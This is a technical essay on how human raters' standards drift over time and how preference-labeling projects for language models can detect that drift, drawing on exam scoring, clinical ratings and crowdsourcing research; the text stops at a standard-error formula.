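Labelers may not know their own criteria until they see what the outputs get wrong. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's criteria as they grade. The researchers gave nine software practitioners up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic tests of a language model's outputs. In the standard task, a model listed the well-known people, places and organizations in 100 tweets, and the participants marked outputs as good or bad.

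Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output with an item that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often the model included one, they wanted to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Others had a rule against hashtags and then had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike". One of them said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

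One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, although it no longer seemed bad to them. Labels can therefore look stable after a person's opinion has changed. Asking people to grade the same item again soon afterward might not reveal the change, because they may remember their earlier choice and repeat it.

The researchers doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would bring new problems. If the researchers are right, each new policy in a preference project could start another round of changes. But they watched nine people for one short session each and let them invent their own criteria. Labelers who follow a developer's instructions have less freedom, although no set of instructions covers every case. Exam markers face a similar problem when unexpected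 answers turn up, and the next section looks at how much their standards move.

A longer test with fixed definitions gives little evidence either way about whether standards moved. The annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* labeled their second batch after the researchers had analyzed the first. If that analysis had influenced the annotators, some of the main findings might have appeared only in the second batch, but for one annotator, most were already present in the first. The other annotator moved two repeated items into the "annoying" category and none out of it, which is too few changes to show a trend.

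### Flaws that become rare

As a policy improves, some flaws almost disappear, and labelers may start to apply the same label to milder cases. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this effect outside AI. When people sorted dots as blue or purple, they began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare. They also began to judge neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and harmless requests as unethical when unethical requests became rare. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it or paid them to resist it.

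A labeler who now rarely sees invented facts might similarly start to count loose paraphrases as invented. That would fit the Arena votes, where the overall share of "both are bad" stayed about the same while the models improved greatly. But adaptation to better outputs would fit the votes at least as well, and Chen and colleagues did not test the first explanation.

Later work extended the effect to other judgments. In *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies*, Dolan (2022) reports a study in which seeing mostly thin bodies changed what people considered a normal weight. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, calls the effect robust in its replication request, *Prevalence-induced concept change*, but asks for new data, ideally from laboratories.

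Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In visual search, such as looking for signs of cancer in medical images, people miss more targets when targets are rare because they become more reluctant to report one. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) examined this conflict between the two lines of research. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people who sort blood cells, draws on their work to explain that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn after each answer if they were right. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports that, in judgments of skin images, the effects of a disease's prevalence carried over to later images.

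Preference labelers seldom get feedback after each choice, although OpenAI's labelers received some from the researchers. This makes it hard to predict whether a project's labelers would start to count more texts as flawed or start to miss real flaws. Either change would affect the reference win rate only if borderline flaws were more common on one side of the comparison, for example if the reference summaries had more small omissions.

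### Strain

The least tested cause is psychological strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that labelers under lasting strain come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user and leave practical advice for later. Their evidence comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers have reported repeated exposure to violent or abusive material, high workloads and little support. There is much less evidence about people who compare outputs for preference training, and none of it shows that strain changed their choices.

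Strain could reach preference labels if a person moves between safety labeling and preference work for the same employer, or if the preference prompts themselves describe abuse, self-harm or some other crisis.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use invented numbers to illustrate how large the effect could be. If strain affects 20% of the labels on a pair and makes the validating answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those labels, the overall preference moves by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Many projects would struggle to distinguish that shift from chance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also expect the shift to be concentrated on prompts about distress, loneliness or loss and to be near zero on neutral questions. A project whose reference comparisons use only neutral prompts could therefore miss it.

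## What exam marking and clinical ratings show about rater drift

Exam programs and clinical researchers were measuring changes in human scoring standards long before anyone trained language models on preferences. Both rely on large numbers of people to assign scores, and expect these raters to apply written criteria the same way for months or years. Researchers in these fields call a change in the raters' standards rater drift. It can cause a candidate to fail an exam with answers that would have passed a year earlier, or make a treatment seem to work when only the standards have changed.

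One long record of exam marking comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs to track changes in what US schoolchildren know. If raters became harsher from one assessment to the next, children could appear to be learning less. In 2022, 128 raters scored more than two million written answers in mathematics, or about 16,000 each, according to NCES.

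### How trend scoring works

NAEP keeps students' answers and the scores they received. When a question returns in a later year, the new raters train with the scoring guide from its first use, which the program rarely changes. According to NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process*, the raters must then score a set of old answers and match the earlier scores closely enough before scoring any new ones. They score more old answers alongside the new ones throughout the scoring period, and must keep meeting the same requirement to continue. The program calls this trend scoring.

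Supervisors compare the old and new scores in two ways. They first check how often an answer received the same score both times. Raters disagree more on complex questions even when they work side by side, so the target depends on how often two raters agreed in the earlier year. NCES wants agreement across years to be within 8 percent of that earlier rate for questions with two or three score levels, and within 10 percent for questions with four to six.

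The other check looks at whether the average score has moved. For each answer, the scoring system subtracts the old score from the new one, and then calculates:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √N)

N is the number of answers that have both scores. Suppose 500 answers score 0.05 points lower on average than before, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then t is −0.05 / (0.5 / √500) ≈ −2.2. According to NCES's *t statistics*, values between −1.5 and 1.5 are acceptable. If t is outside that range, the raters stop work while the trainer and the supervisor decide what to do. They usually discuss answers with the raters or retrain them.

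This check is sensitive, and NCES estimates that about 15% of the checks on a large sample will fail when nothing is wrong. That rate may be reasonable when a false alarm only means that a team of ten or twelve people has to pause and talk, but it would be too high if every alarm led a project to throw away a month of labels.

NAEP needs both checks because agreement alone can miss a shift in one direction. Suppose two raters in the earlier year agree on 87% of answers, and the second rater scores 6.5% one point higher and 6.5% one point lower. In the later year, the new raters still score 6.5% one point higher but score 14.5% one point lower. Agreement falls only to 79%, which is acceptable for a four-level question, but the average score drops by 0.08 points. With 1,000 answers, t would be about −5.6.

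### Three questions rescored after eight years

In 2020, NAEP raters rescored 1,000 answers to each of three questions from a reading test that nine-year-olds took in 2012. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* gives the results. For comparison, NCES's *Item-by-item interrater agreement, reading long-term trend assessment, by age* shows how often two raters agreed in 2012, when the program had about 620 answers to each question scored twice. The two sources label the questions differently, so the table matches them by block number and number of score levels.

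| Question block | Score levels | Agreement within 2012 | Agreement between 2012 and 2020 | Change in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R21 | 5 | 83% | 77% | −6 (2.0) |
| R23 | 4 | 95% | 93% | −2 (1.2) |
| R24 | 4 | 87% | 83% | −4 (1.8) |

All three questions meet NAEP's target, but agreement fell on each. The fall on the first is three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Raters eight years apart seem to have agreed slightly less often than raters in the same year. NCES lists the agreement rates without the average scores, so these figures don't show whether the 2020 raters were harsher, more lenient or less consistent.

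The samples were large compared with those in the drift checks described so far. NCES lists 800 or 900 rescored answers for each of a series of questions in its 2013 reading assessment, more than twice the earlier estimate for each batch of OpenAI's sup4 comparisons.

### When the choice of old papers creates drift

Trend scoring can raise a false alarm about drift if the program selects old papers by their original scores. Selecting them this way is useful when few students earn the top score, because a random sample may contain too few top-scoring answers to show whether raters still recognize them. But some answers with a rare score got it by mistake, and a second rater will often give those answers a more common score.

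Suppose raters mark answers as 0 or 1 and give 80% of them a 1. The raters are imperfect, but their standards never change. A second rater then marks a random sample of 200 answers, 160 of which first got a 1. The second rater gives a 1 to 90% of those 160 (144 answers) and to 40% of the other 40 (16 answers), so the total is still 160.

Now suppose the program picks 100 answers with each score. The second rater gives a 1 to 90 of the answers that originally got a 1 and to 40 of the others. The number of 1s rises from 100 to 130, and t is about 4.4, so the raters look much more lenient than before. The agreement rate also falls, from 84% in the random sample to 75% in this sample. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that both statistics NAEP relies on can mislead in this way. This could account for some of the fall in the table above if the 2020 sample contained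 more answers with rare scores than the 2012 sample.

*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) tests a solution that uses second scores from the original year. The method takes only the answers that first received a particular score, such as 0, and compares the second scores they got that year with the scores they got in the later one. In the example, 40% of the 0s became 1s in the original year. If 40% also become 1s in the later year, there is no sign of drift, however many 0s the sample contains. The method repeats this comparison for each score and combines the results.

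Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, 1,000 times each. The quality of an answer stayed fixed between the two scorings, and drift made a good score harder or easier to get. Without drift, the usual t test produced far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of each score, but it worked properly when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original papers. Six versions of the alternative method averaged false alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.2%, whichever way the papers were selected. They detected 75% to 79% of the simulated changes on average, but fewer when the samples or shifts were small.

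A preference project could make the same mistake by choosing reference comparisons on which early labelers were unanimous. Some of those pairs are close calls on which three labelers happened to agree, so later labels will be more divided even if nobody's criteria have changed. The project can avoid this by picking pairs at random, or by collecting a second set of labels in the first period and using only that set as the baseline.

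### Separating the rater from the work

Most exam programs cannot have every rater score every paper. A low score may therefore mean that the paper was weak, the question was hard or the rater was strict. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates these separately. For a question scored 0 or 1, it assumes:

P(score of 1) = σ(θ − δ − α)

Here θ is the quality of the student's work, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the rater, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. If θ − δ is 1, a rater with a severity of 0 gives a score of 1 in 73% of cases. A stricter rater with a severity of 0.5 does so in 62%. For questions with more levels, the model applies the same idea to each step up the scale:

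ln(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The extra term τₖ is the difficulty of getting from score k − 1 to score k.

To study drift, researchers use models that allow a rater's severity to change over time. The severity of rater j in period t can be modeled as αⱼ + γₜ + εⱼₜ, where αⱼ is the rater's usual severity, γₜ is a shift common to all raters in that period, and εⱼₜ is the rater's own deviation from the sum of the two. A program can retrain one strict rater, but a shift in γₜ affects every paper marked in that period.

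The common shift is also the hardest part to estimate. Suppose all raters become harsher by 0.4 while marking new papers. In the example above, the chance of a 1 falls from 73% to 65%. It would fall by the same amount if the raters had stayed the same and the new students were weaker by 0.4, because the formula contains only the difference. Having several raters mark the same new papers shows who is strict relative to the others, but not whether they have all become harsher. For that, the program needs papers from an earlier period, whose quality cannot have changed. Reference comparisons serve the same purpose in a preference project.

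### How much raters' standards have moved

*Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) studied raters marking an essay from California's Golden State Examination. It used a related model to estimate each rater's severity in five successive periods, and found that the raters drifted toward the mean. If strict raters become milder while lenient ones become harsher, the average score may hardly change, but a student's score depends less on who marks the paper. Measurement error can produce a similar pattern, because the raters who look most extreme in one period look that way partly by chance.

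During the scoring, Hoskens and Wilson also gave feedback about drift to the group leaders, who passed it on to the raters. They planned to compare this with a control condition, but the comparison failed, and they suspected contamination. The study therefore gives little guidance on whether telling raters about their drift corrects it. A preference project testing this would have to keep labelers who receive feedback from discussing it with those who don't, which is difficult if they share a chat room.

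Over longer periods, a rater's past severity can be a poor predictor of their current severity. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of raters who marked the writing paper of a national English exam between 2002 and 2014. Their severity and consistency were both unstable, and predicting either from one year's exam to the next was difficult but not impossible. A project that measured each labeler's habits only at hiring could not safely use those measurements to correct labels years later.

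Other evidence suggests that changes in how raters score individual parts of a test can have little combined effect on final scores. In *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, the test-scoring company Measurement Incorporated summarizes its own research. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable, while raters became slightly harsher on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes moved students' final scores by less than one point, on scales that were 432 to 582 points wide.

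The company has an interest in showing that its scoring is stable, but the small effect is plausible for a program with training, written criteria and constant checks. Final scores on such tests also usually combine many questions, some of which a machine scores, so drift on one essay has limited influence. A reward model has no machine-scored portion to limit the effect of drift. The essay result also shows that a single severity number can miss drift, since opposite changes in two traits can leave the total almost unchanged.

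### Raters who drift together

Psychologists who record behavior by direct observation have known since the 1970s about a problem called consensual observer drift. Observers who train and work together gradually settle on shared interpretations of the categories, such as what counts as "disruptive" in a classroom. They still agree with one another but may no longer agree with other groups or with their own earlier standard.

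Agreement between observers cannot reveal drift they share, and the same is true of the labelers' agreement rates discussed earlier. If two observers both stop counting whispers, they record fewer disruptive acts but still agree with each other. Discussion can make the drift worse, because an observer who still counts whispers may be pressured to stop.

Clinical studies use several procedures against drift, but some of them cannot show whether raters kept the same standard throughout. For *Disentangling Anhedonia and Self-Stigma in Schizophrenia Using Bayesian Network Analysis*, three psychiatrists trained together on written cases and met regularly to watch for drift while they rated patients' symptoms. On three interviews that they all rated, their agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The researchers treat these figures cautiously because there were so few interviews.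 Even with many more interviews, high agreement would not show that the psychiatrists rated the last patient by the same standard as the first.

An outside rater helps if that person's own standard is stable. In *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis*, a coordinator also rates each assessor's interviews until the two agree more than 80% of the time, and repeats the exercise every four to six months. This would catch an assessor who drifts away from the coordinator but miss a change that they share. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* describes five trials whose sponsors had raters from outside the clinics score audio recordings of the interviews. These raters are less likely to pick up a clinic's habits. A project can also keep the recordings and have them scored again a year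 later, much like NAEP's old papers.

The *Protocol* for a study of moving seats for children with cerebral palsy comes closest to a reference comparison. Its raters train on a set of videos and score the same videos again at the end of the study, when they have finished their work and can no longer correct it. The teams in *The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning* instead repeated their exercise with written and video cases after every 20 new participants at a site.

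### Clinicians checked after one and three years

*Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* describes a study that compared clinicians' ratings with criterion scores, which served as the correct answers, at certification and again one and three years later. The clinicians used a scale that measures how well children function at school, at home and in other areas of life. The first two rounds included 315 clinicians, and the last included 193.

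The average correlation between a clinician's total scores and the criterion was 0.990 at certification, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three. The correlation for the behavior part of the scale changed most, falling from 0.953 to 0.885 after one year and then recovering to 0.945. The clinicians also differed more at one year, when the standard deviation of the correlations was 0.17, compared with 0.06 before and after.

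These results suggest that trained people can keep ranking cases the same way for years. They are weaker evidence about severity, because a correlation ignores any change that shifts all the scores by the same amount. If the correct scores for three children are 40, 80 and 120, a clinician who gives 50, 90 and 130 rates every child 10 points too high, but the correlation is still perfect. The 122 clinicians missing from the last round may also have drifted more than those who stayed. The clinicians were renewing their certification, so they may have taken more care with the test cases than with their daily work, which is a good reason to hide fixed items among ordinary ones.

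### What applies to preference labels

Almost all of these exam and clinical scores are absolute judgments against a written standard, which limits what we can predict from them about preference labels. A labeler can become harsher toward two outputs without changing the choice between them, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies and the 2024 Arena votes suggest. The severity term α in the Rasch model also cancels when two outputs are compared, so severity drift, which exam programs measure most often, matters least for relative judgments. It does matter when labelers judge whether an answer is safe or acceptable, and projects could copy NAEP's procedure almost directly for those labels.

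Labelers' choices can still change when they come to value one quality more than another. Changes in how raters score individual traits, like those in Measurement Incorporated's essay scores, are therefore more relevant to preference labeling than changes in overall severity, but few of the studies report trait-level changes.

Preference projects also lack some of the conditions that keep exam raters consistent. NAEP raters work on one question at a time, with example answers for each score, and on harder questions they must first match at least 70% of a set of expert scores. The scoring guide then stays nearly the same for as long as the question is used. A preference labeler may go from a recipe to a legal question in a few minutes, under instructions that the developer is still revising. Students' answers also change slowly from year to year, while a new version of the model can make a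 kind of mistake that no labeler has seen before. The small drift in well-run exam programs is therefore probably closer to a best case for preference projects than to a typical one.

The finding about observers carries over more fully, since people can come to share a preference for shorter answers as easily as a definition of disruptive behavior. OpenAI's close contact with its labelers carried that risk. According to NAEP's *Scoring Monitoring*, trainers must keep the whole team from drifting away from the standard, and they use sets of calibration papers to do it. A preference project can give its labelers fixed comparisons for the same purpose, but if the trainers discuss those comparisons with the labelers, it needs a separate set to measure drift, because the labelers may remember the answers they were taught.

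## Choosing the reference comparisons

A project that runs a drift check must decide which reference pairs to show labelers, how often to show them, and whether to also use the labels for training. Little published work tests these choices on people who label preferences. Most of the evidence comes from general crowdsourcing and from evaluations with a language model as the judge. However, a project can answer several of these questions with simple arithmetic using the Bradley–Terry formula.

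### Saved outputs or fresh samples

The project can save the baseline's outputs once and reuse them, or keep the model and generate new outputs for each batch. Saved outputs are safer because if a text is the same in March and September, a change in how often labelers prefer it can't come from the text.

Fresh samples can change if the model or its settings change. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 of the 129 models on Chatbot Arena because their names could point to different versions over time. The settings behind a fixed version can change too, and only eight models passed the researchers' strict test for stable answer length. A project that runs its own baseline can remove most of this risk by storing the weights and every setting.

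The main advantage of fresh samples is variety, since labelers can't recognize a text they have never seen. The project can also get much of that variety from saved outputs, for example by sampling five outputs for each of 200 prompts at the start and saving all 1,000.

### The same prompts or new ones

Repeating the same prompts in every batch removes the noise that comes from sampling new prompts, but improves precision only slightly. Suppose labelers choose the reference output 80% of the time on half the prompts and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. A batch of 200 new prompts will rarely contain equal numbers of each kind, and this variation raises the standard error of the batch's rate from about 3.2 percentage points to 3.5.

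They matter more when the mix of prompts changes. If a project took its new prompts from current user requests, 70% of a later batch might be of the first kind. The reference win rate would then rise to 68% even if the labelers had not changed. Chen and colleagues therefore consider fixed pairs of prompts and answers a stricter anchor than unchanged models answering new prompts.

New prompts can still work if the project draws them at random from a list it froze at the start. Each prompt also needs a reference output. OpenAI had an unusually good supply of these because Reddit users had summarized their own posts, and 123,169 posts remained after filtering, according to Stiennon and colleagues. If people have to write the reference outputs for the project, a few hundred fixed pairs are more realistic.

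### Hiding and rotating the pairs

Labelers who notice a reference comparison may treat it differently from their other work. Crowdsourcing projects have a similar problem with gold questions, which have known answers and are used to test workers. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that projects mix gold questions with ordinary ones to hide them, but that workers can still identify them collectively and then pay more attention to them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that small pools of gold questions make this worse, because the questions repeat and workers flag them.

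Reference comparisons have no known answer for labelers to look up or share. But a labeler who remembers a pair may repeat an earlier choice, which would hide within-labeler drift. The labeler may also discuss the pair with colleagues until they all agree on an answer.

It is unclear how much people remember of their earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same saved pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, so they could have been repeating remembered choices most of the time only if their other choices were very unstable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating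 was within one point of the original. That could reflect either memory or steady judgment.

Reversing the order of a pair makes it harder to recognize, but a labeler who favors whichever response is on the left will then seem to have changed their preference. Randomizing the order of every comparison in every batch is better, because this bias averages out.

With enough labelers, a project can use a rota to avoid repeats. Suppose 20 labelers judge 200 reference comparisons a week between them. The project divides the pairs into 20 blocks of ten, gives each labeler a different block, and moves everyone on to the next block each week. All 200 pairs appear in every batch, but nobody sees the same pair twice in 20 weeks. A new labeler can take over the sequence of someone who leaves. However, because each person judges different pairs every week, individual records are noisier than they would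 be with exact repeats.

The pairs also need to look like the rest of the work. In OpenAI's project this was easy, because about 44% of the comparisons used for the final reward models had a human-written summary on one side, paired with outputs from 20 different policies. The position of the pairs matters too, because if they always came last in a session, fatigue would affect their labels more than the others. The study of a rhetorical figure, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, presented its items in random order, so any drift would have affected all groups of papers about equally.

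Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested how many fixed items a check needs when a language model is the judge. Before monitoring began, Li set aside items with human scores, then had the judge rescore them at regular intervals among the ordinary items. In one experiment, a newer model replaced the judge and gave slightly more lenient scores. With 200 fixed items and one at every fifth position, the check detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on a dataset of assistant responses. With 50 fixed items and one at every twentieth position, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs.

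Li changed both the number of items and their frequency, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The judge also had no memory of earlier items, so repeating them was harmless. A project with human labelers would probably need a larger set for the same number of judgments.

Even a large set needs replacing eventually. New pairs have their own starting rate, so the project has to run the old and new sets side by side for a few batches. If the log-odds of choosing the reference rose by 0.2 on the old set before the overlap and by 0.1 on the new set afterward, the total rise is 0.3, provided both sets are sensitive to the same criteria. Each replacement also adds error, so replacing pairs too often makes slow drift harder to see. With the same number of labels at every point, one replacement makes the standard error of the total about 40% larger than in an unbroken series.

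### Whether to train on the labels

Training on the reference comparisons did not bias OpenAI's check, but there are still good reasons to keep repeated pairs out of training. Under the rota above, the project would collect 4,000 labels on only 200 pairs in 20 weeks. Training a reward model on all of them would give each pair 20 times the weight of a pair labeled once.

Li also kept the fixed items out of the data used to set up the main quality monitor, so that evidence about the judge stayed separate from evidence about the system. The argument for training on the labels is cost, since 200 reference comparisons in a batch of 4,000 use 5% of the labeling budget. A project with plenty of prompts can compromise by training on pairs it shows only once, as long as it marks them in the dataset.

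### Why the starting rate matters

A change in labelers' criteria moves a reference win rate more when the rate is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. Suppose the change raises the log-odds of choosing the reference output by 0.4 on every pair. The table shows the effect for different starting rates. The last column assumes 200 labels after the change and a precisely known starting rate.

| Starting rate | Rate after the shift | Change (points) | Change in standard errors |
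|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 77.7% | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 85.6% | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 | 1.0 |

A change of 2.8 standard errors would rarely happen by chance, but a change of 1 often would. When 95% of labels already favor the reference, few are left to switch to it. The check detects drift away from the reference somewhat better, because a fall of 0.4 in the log-odds lowers the share from 95% to 92.7%, a change of 1.5 standard errors.

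Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found a similar problem in tests that rank models by comparing each one with a single fixed opponent. They tried 22 opponents on 750 prompts, with language models as judges. The strongest opponent, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so two-thirds of the comparisons did not help rank the others. Models from the middle of the ranking were generally better opponents. They were ranking models rather than checking for drift, but one-sided comparisons waste labels in a drift check too.

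Differences in length can make win rates lopsided. *Language Model Council* (2024) describes a test that at first compared every model with GPT-4-0613, an OpenAI model from 2023. The other models won very often. The researchers attributed this to GPT-4-0613's short answers, which averaged 173 words when the suggested limit was 250. OpenAI's summarization baselines, by contrast, were probably good choices, since labelers preferred the reference summaries to one large supervised model only 57% of the time.

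Each pair needs to be a fairly close call, so an average near 50% across all the pairs is not enough. If labelers choose the reference 95% of the time on half the pairs and 5% of the time on the other half, the average is 50%, but a rise of 0.4 in the log-odds on every pair moves it only to 51.9%. Pairs of almost identical outputs don't help either, because labelers will stay near 50% on them whatever criteria they apply.

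The most useful pairs are close because each output is better in a different way. Stiennon and colleagues give an example with two summaries of a Reddit post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One captures the general situation but claims that she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she doesn't explicitly say. The other is entirely accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. If labelers came to care more about accuracy, more of them would probably choose the second.

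Individual labelers are less consistent on close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found low consistency for slight preferences and therefore used only strong ones to test its models. A drift check needs close calls, so it averages many labels to make up for the inconsistency. Choosing pairs because early votes were evenly split also creates the selection problem described for exam papers, so the project should collect a second set of labels to establish the starting rate.

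### What a single set of pairs can miss

Drift may not affect the reference win rate at all if labelers change their minds about a quality on which the two outputs don't differ. Suppose labelers care about accuracy and length, and that the log-odds of choosing the reference output are:

w_accuracy × (difference in accuracy) + w_length × (difference in length)

Each difference is the reference's value minus the baseline's. The weight on accuracy stays at 0.4, while the weight on length rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

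| How the reference differs from the baseline | Reference win rate before | Reference win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more accurate | 60% | 60% |
| One unit longer | 55% | 69% |
| One unit more accurate and one unit longer | 65% | 77% |
| One unit more accurate and one unit shorter | 55% | 40% |

Labelers now value length four times as much as before, but a project that used only the pairs in the first row would not detect this. More labels would not help, because the true rate for those pairs is still 60%. For the pairs in the last row, the same change turns a majority for the reference into a majority for the baseline.

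Opposite shifts can also cancel. If the weight on accuracy falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while the weight on length rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the pairs in the third row stay at 65% because the weights still add up to 0.6. Changes can also cancel across pairs, as in the earlier example of Arena voters who come to prefer shorter answers. If half the references in a set are one unit longer and half are one unit shorter, the average stays at 50% whatever weight labelers give to length.

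### Several sets of pairs

A project can track changes in several weights by using several sets of reference comparisons, each of which differs mainly on one criterion. The change in a set's log-odds is the sum, over all criteria, of the change in the criterion's weight times the difference on that criterion. Each set therefore gives one equation, so tracking three weights requires at least three sets with different mixtures of qualities.

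A set meant to track one criterion can still be used if its outputs also differ on others. Suppose the references in the accuracy set are one unit more accurate but also half a unit longer. When the weight on length rises by 0.6, their win rate goes from 62% to 69%, a rise of 0.3 in the log-odds. If the project measures the rise of 0.6 with the length set, it can subtract half of that from the 0.3 rise in the accuracy set and conclude that the weight on accuracy has not changed. This correction requires knowing roughly how much the outputs in each set differ on every criterion.

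The labeling instructions are a good place to look for criteria. OpenAI asked its labelers to consider a summary's essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style, with more weight on those earlier in the list. It gave no firm rule for trading one against another and told labelers they would "pick up" the balance through practice and feedback. The weights could therefore shift as labelers gained experience, so trade-offs between these qualities are worth monitoring.

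Length probably deserves its own set of reference comparisons in most projects. In OpenAI's final evaluation, controlling for length lowered the preference for the trained policies' summaries by about 5 points. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public set of preference labels, reports that a policy trained with its English reward model wrote much longer answers. The researchers suspect that the labels used to train that reward model favored longer responses.

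The same cause can shift scores on some criteria more than others. Li told a language model judge to score summaries more strictly, and its average score fell by 0.193 for coverage but only 0.097 for accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. A check that tracked only accuracy would have measured a shift about half as large as the one in coverage. Human labelers may react differently.

There are two practical ways to build the sets. The first is to use ratings of separate qualities to find pairs with, for example, equal accuracy and different coverage. OpenAI's labelers also gave some summaries ratings of this kind, scoring them from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The second is to have a person edit one quality of an output and leave the rest alone. Stiennon and colleagues used human-written edits to test their reward model, and the same method would work here. The edits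 have to be small, because an obvious error would push the rate toward 95%, where it barely changes when labelers drift.

Each additional set also leaves fewer labels for each set, so a project with 600 reference comparisons per batch might choose two single-criterion sets and a general one, with 200 labels each. The general set should resemble the outputs that labelers currently judge, because labelers may change how they judge a quality that nobody listed in advance.

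### When old pairs stop resembling current outputs

A general set becomes less useful as the policies improve. Early summaries might differ mostly in how many invented facts they contain, while later ones are all accurate and differ in tone. If labelers then start to prefer a warmer tone, their labels on pairs saved in the first month may not change, because neither output is warmer than the other. The reference win rate would stay steady while the labels on new outputs changed.

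Old pairs can also make a real change in the labelers look more important than it is for the labels the project is collecting now. If labelers become much stricter about invented facts, their labels on the early pairs will change, even though few of the current policy's outputs contain invented facts.

To keep up with new policies, the project can save some outputs from each one and use them as an additional baseline. It should keep using the older set too, to avoid the difficulty with OpenAI's changing baselines. Li similarly recommends refreshing the fixed items periodically if the standard behind their human scores changes.

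Better policies can also push the starting rate toward an extreme. Labelers preferred summaries from OpenAI's largest feedback-trained policy to the human-written references about 70% of the time, which would give a reference win rate of about 30%. A 30% rate is as sensitive to drift as a 70% rate. If a later policy won 95% of the time, the project would need stronger reference outputs, perhaps written by specialists or chosen from the best saved outputs of another model.

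### Recording the standard for "good enough"

Labelers can become harder to satisfy and still prefer the same output, as the threshold model of Arena voting illustrated. Reference comparisons in which labelers only choose between outputs would miss this change.

Chen and colleagues suggest recording a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability for every comparison. In a drift check, labelers would first pick the better output and then say whether each output is good enough. The choices give the reference win rate, and the acceptability judgments show whether the labelers' standard has changed.

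Asking labelers which output is better and whether either is acceptable in a single question, as Arena does with its "both are bad" button, can distort the reference win rate. Suppose a set has 50 pairs with at least one strong output, on which labelers choose the reference 60% of the time, and 50 pairs of weak outputs, on which they choose it 40% of the time. The reference win rate is 50%. If labelers then become stricter and reject both outputs in every weak pair, only the strong pairs count and the rate rises to 60%, even though no one has changed their mind about which output is better. If labelers had to pick a winner and judged acceptability separately, the win rate would have stayed at 50% and the share of acceptable outputs would have fallen.

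The starting rate matters for the acceptability question too. If labelers accept 98% of the saved outputs and the log-odds of acceptance fall by 0.4, the rate drops only to 97%, a change of about 1 standard error with 200 labels. The same shift is easier to detect with a stricter question. OpenAI's labelers gave reference summaries the top overall score 23% of the time, and a 0.4 fall in log-odds would lower that share to about 17%, a change of 2.1 standard errors with 200 labels.

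The question should also leave room for judgment. OpenAI's scoring guide capped the accuracy score at 5 if a summary contained anything, however small, that was not in the post. A firm rule like that should help keep scores consistent, but that consistency may hide a rise in what labelers expect from outputs in general. Asking labelers whether they would be satisfied with the output as a user is more likely to reveal such a rise.

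## Measuring the reference win rate and setting an alarm

Setting an alarm requires knowing how far the reference win rate can move by chance. This section's example is a project that collects 200 reference comparisons in each weekly batch. Over a long period, its labelers have preferred the reference output 60% of the time. Then, in one batch, they prefer it in 104 of the 200 comparisons, or 52%.

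If labelers can call a tie, the project should decide how to count ties before it sees results. Counting a tie as half a win for each side is usually safer than leaving it out, since dropped ties can distort the win rate just as "both are bad" votes can.

### Chance variation in one batch

If the labels are independent and the true rate is p, the standard error of the observed rate in n labels is:

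√(p(1 − p) / n)

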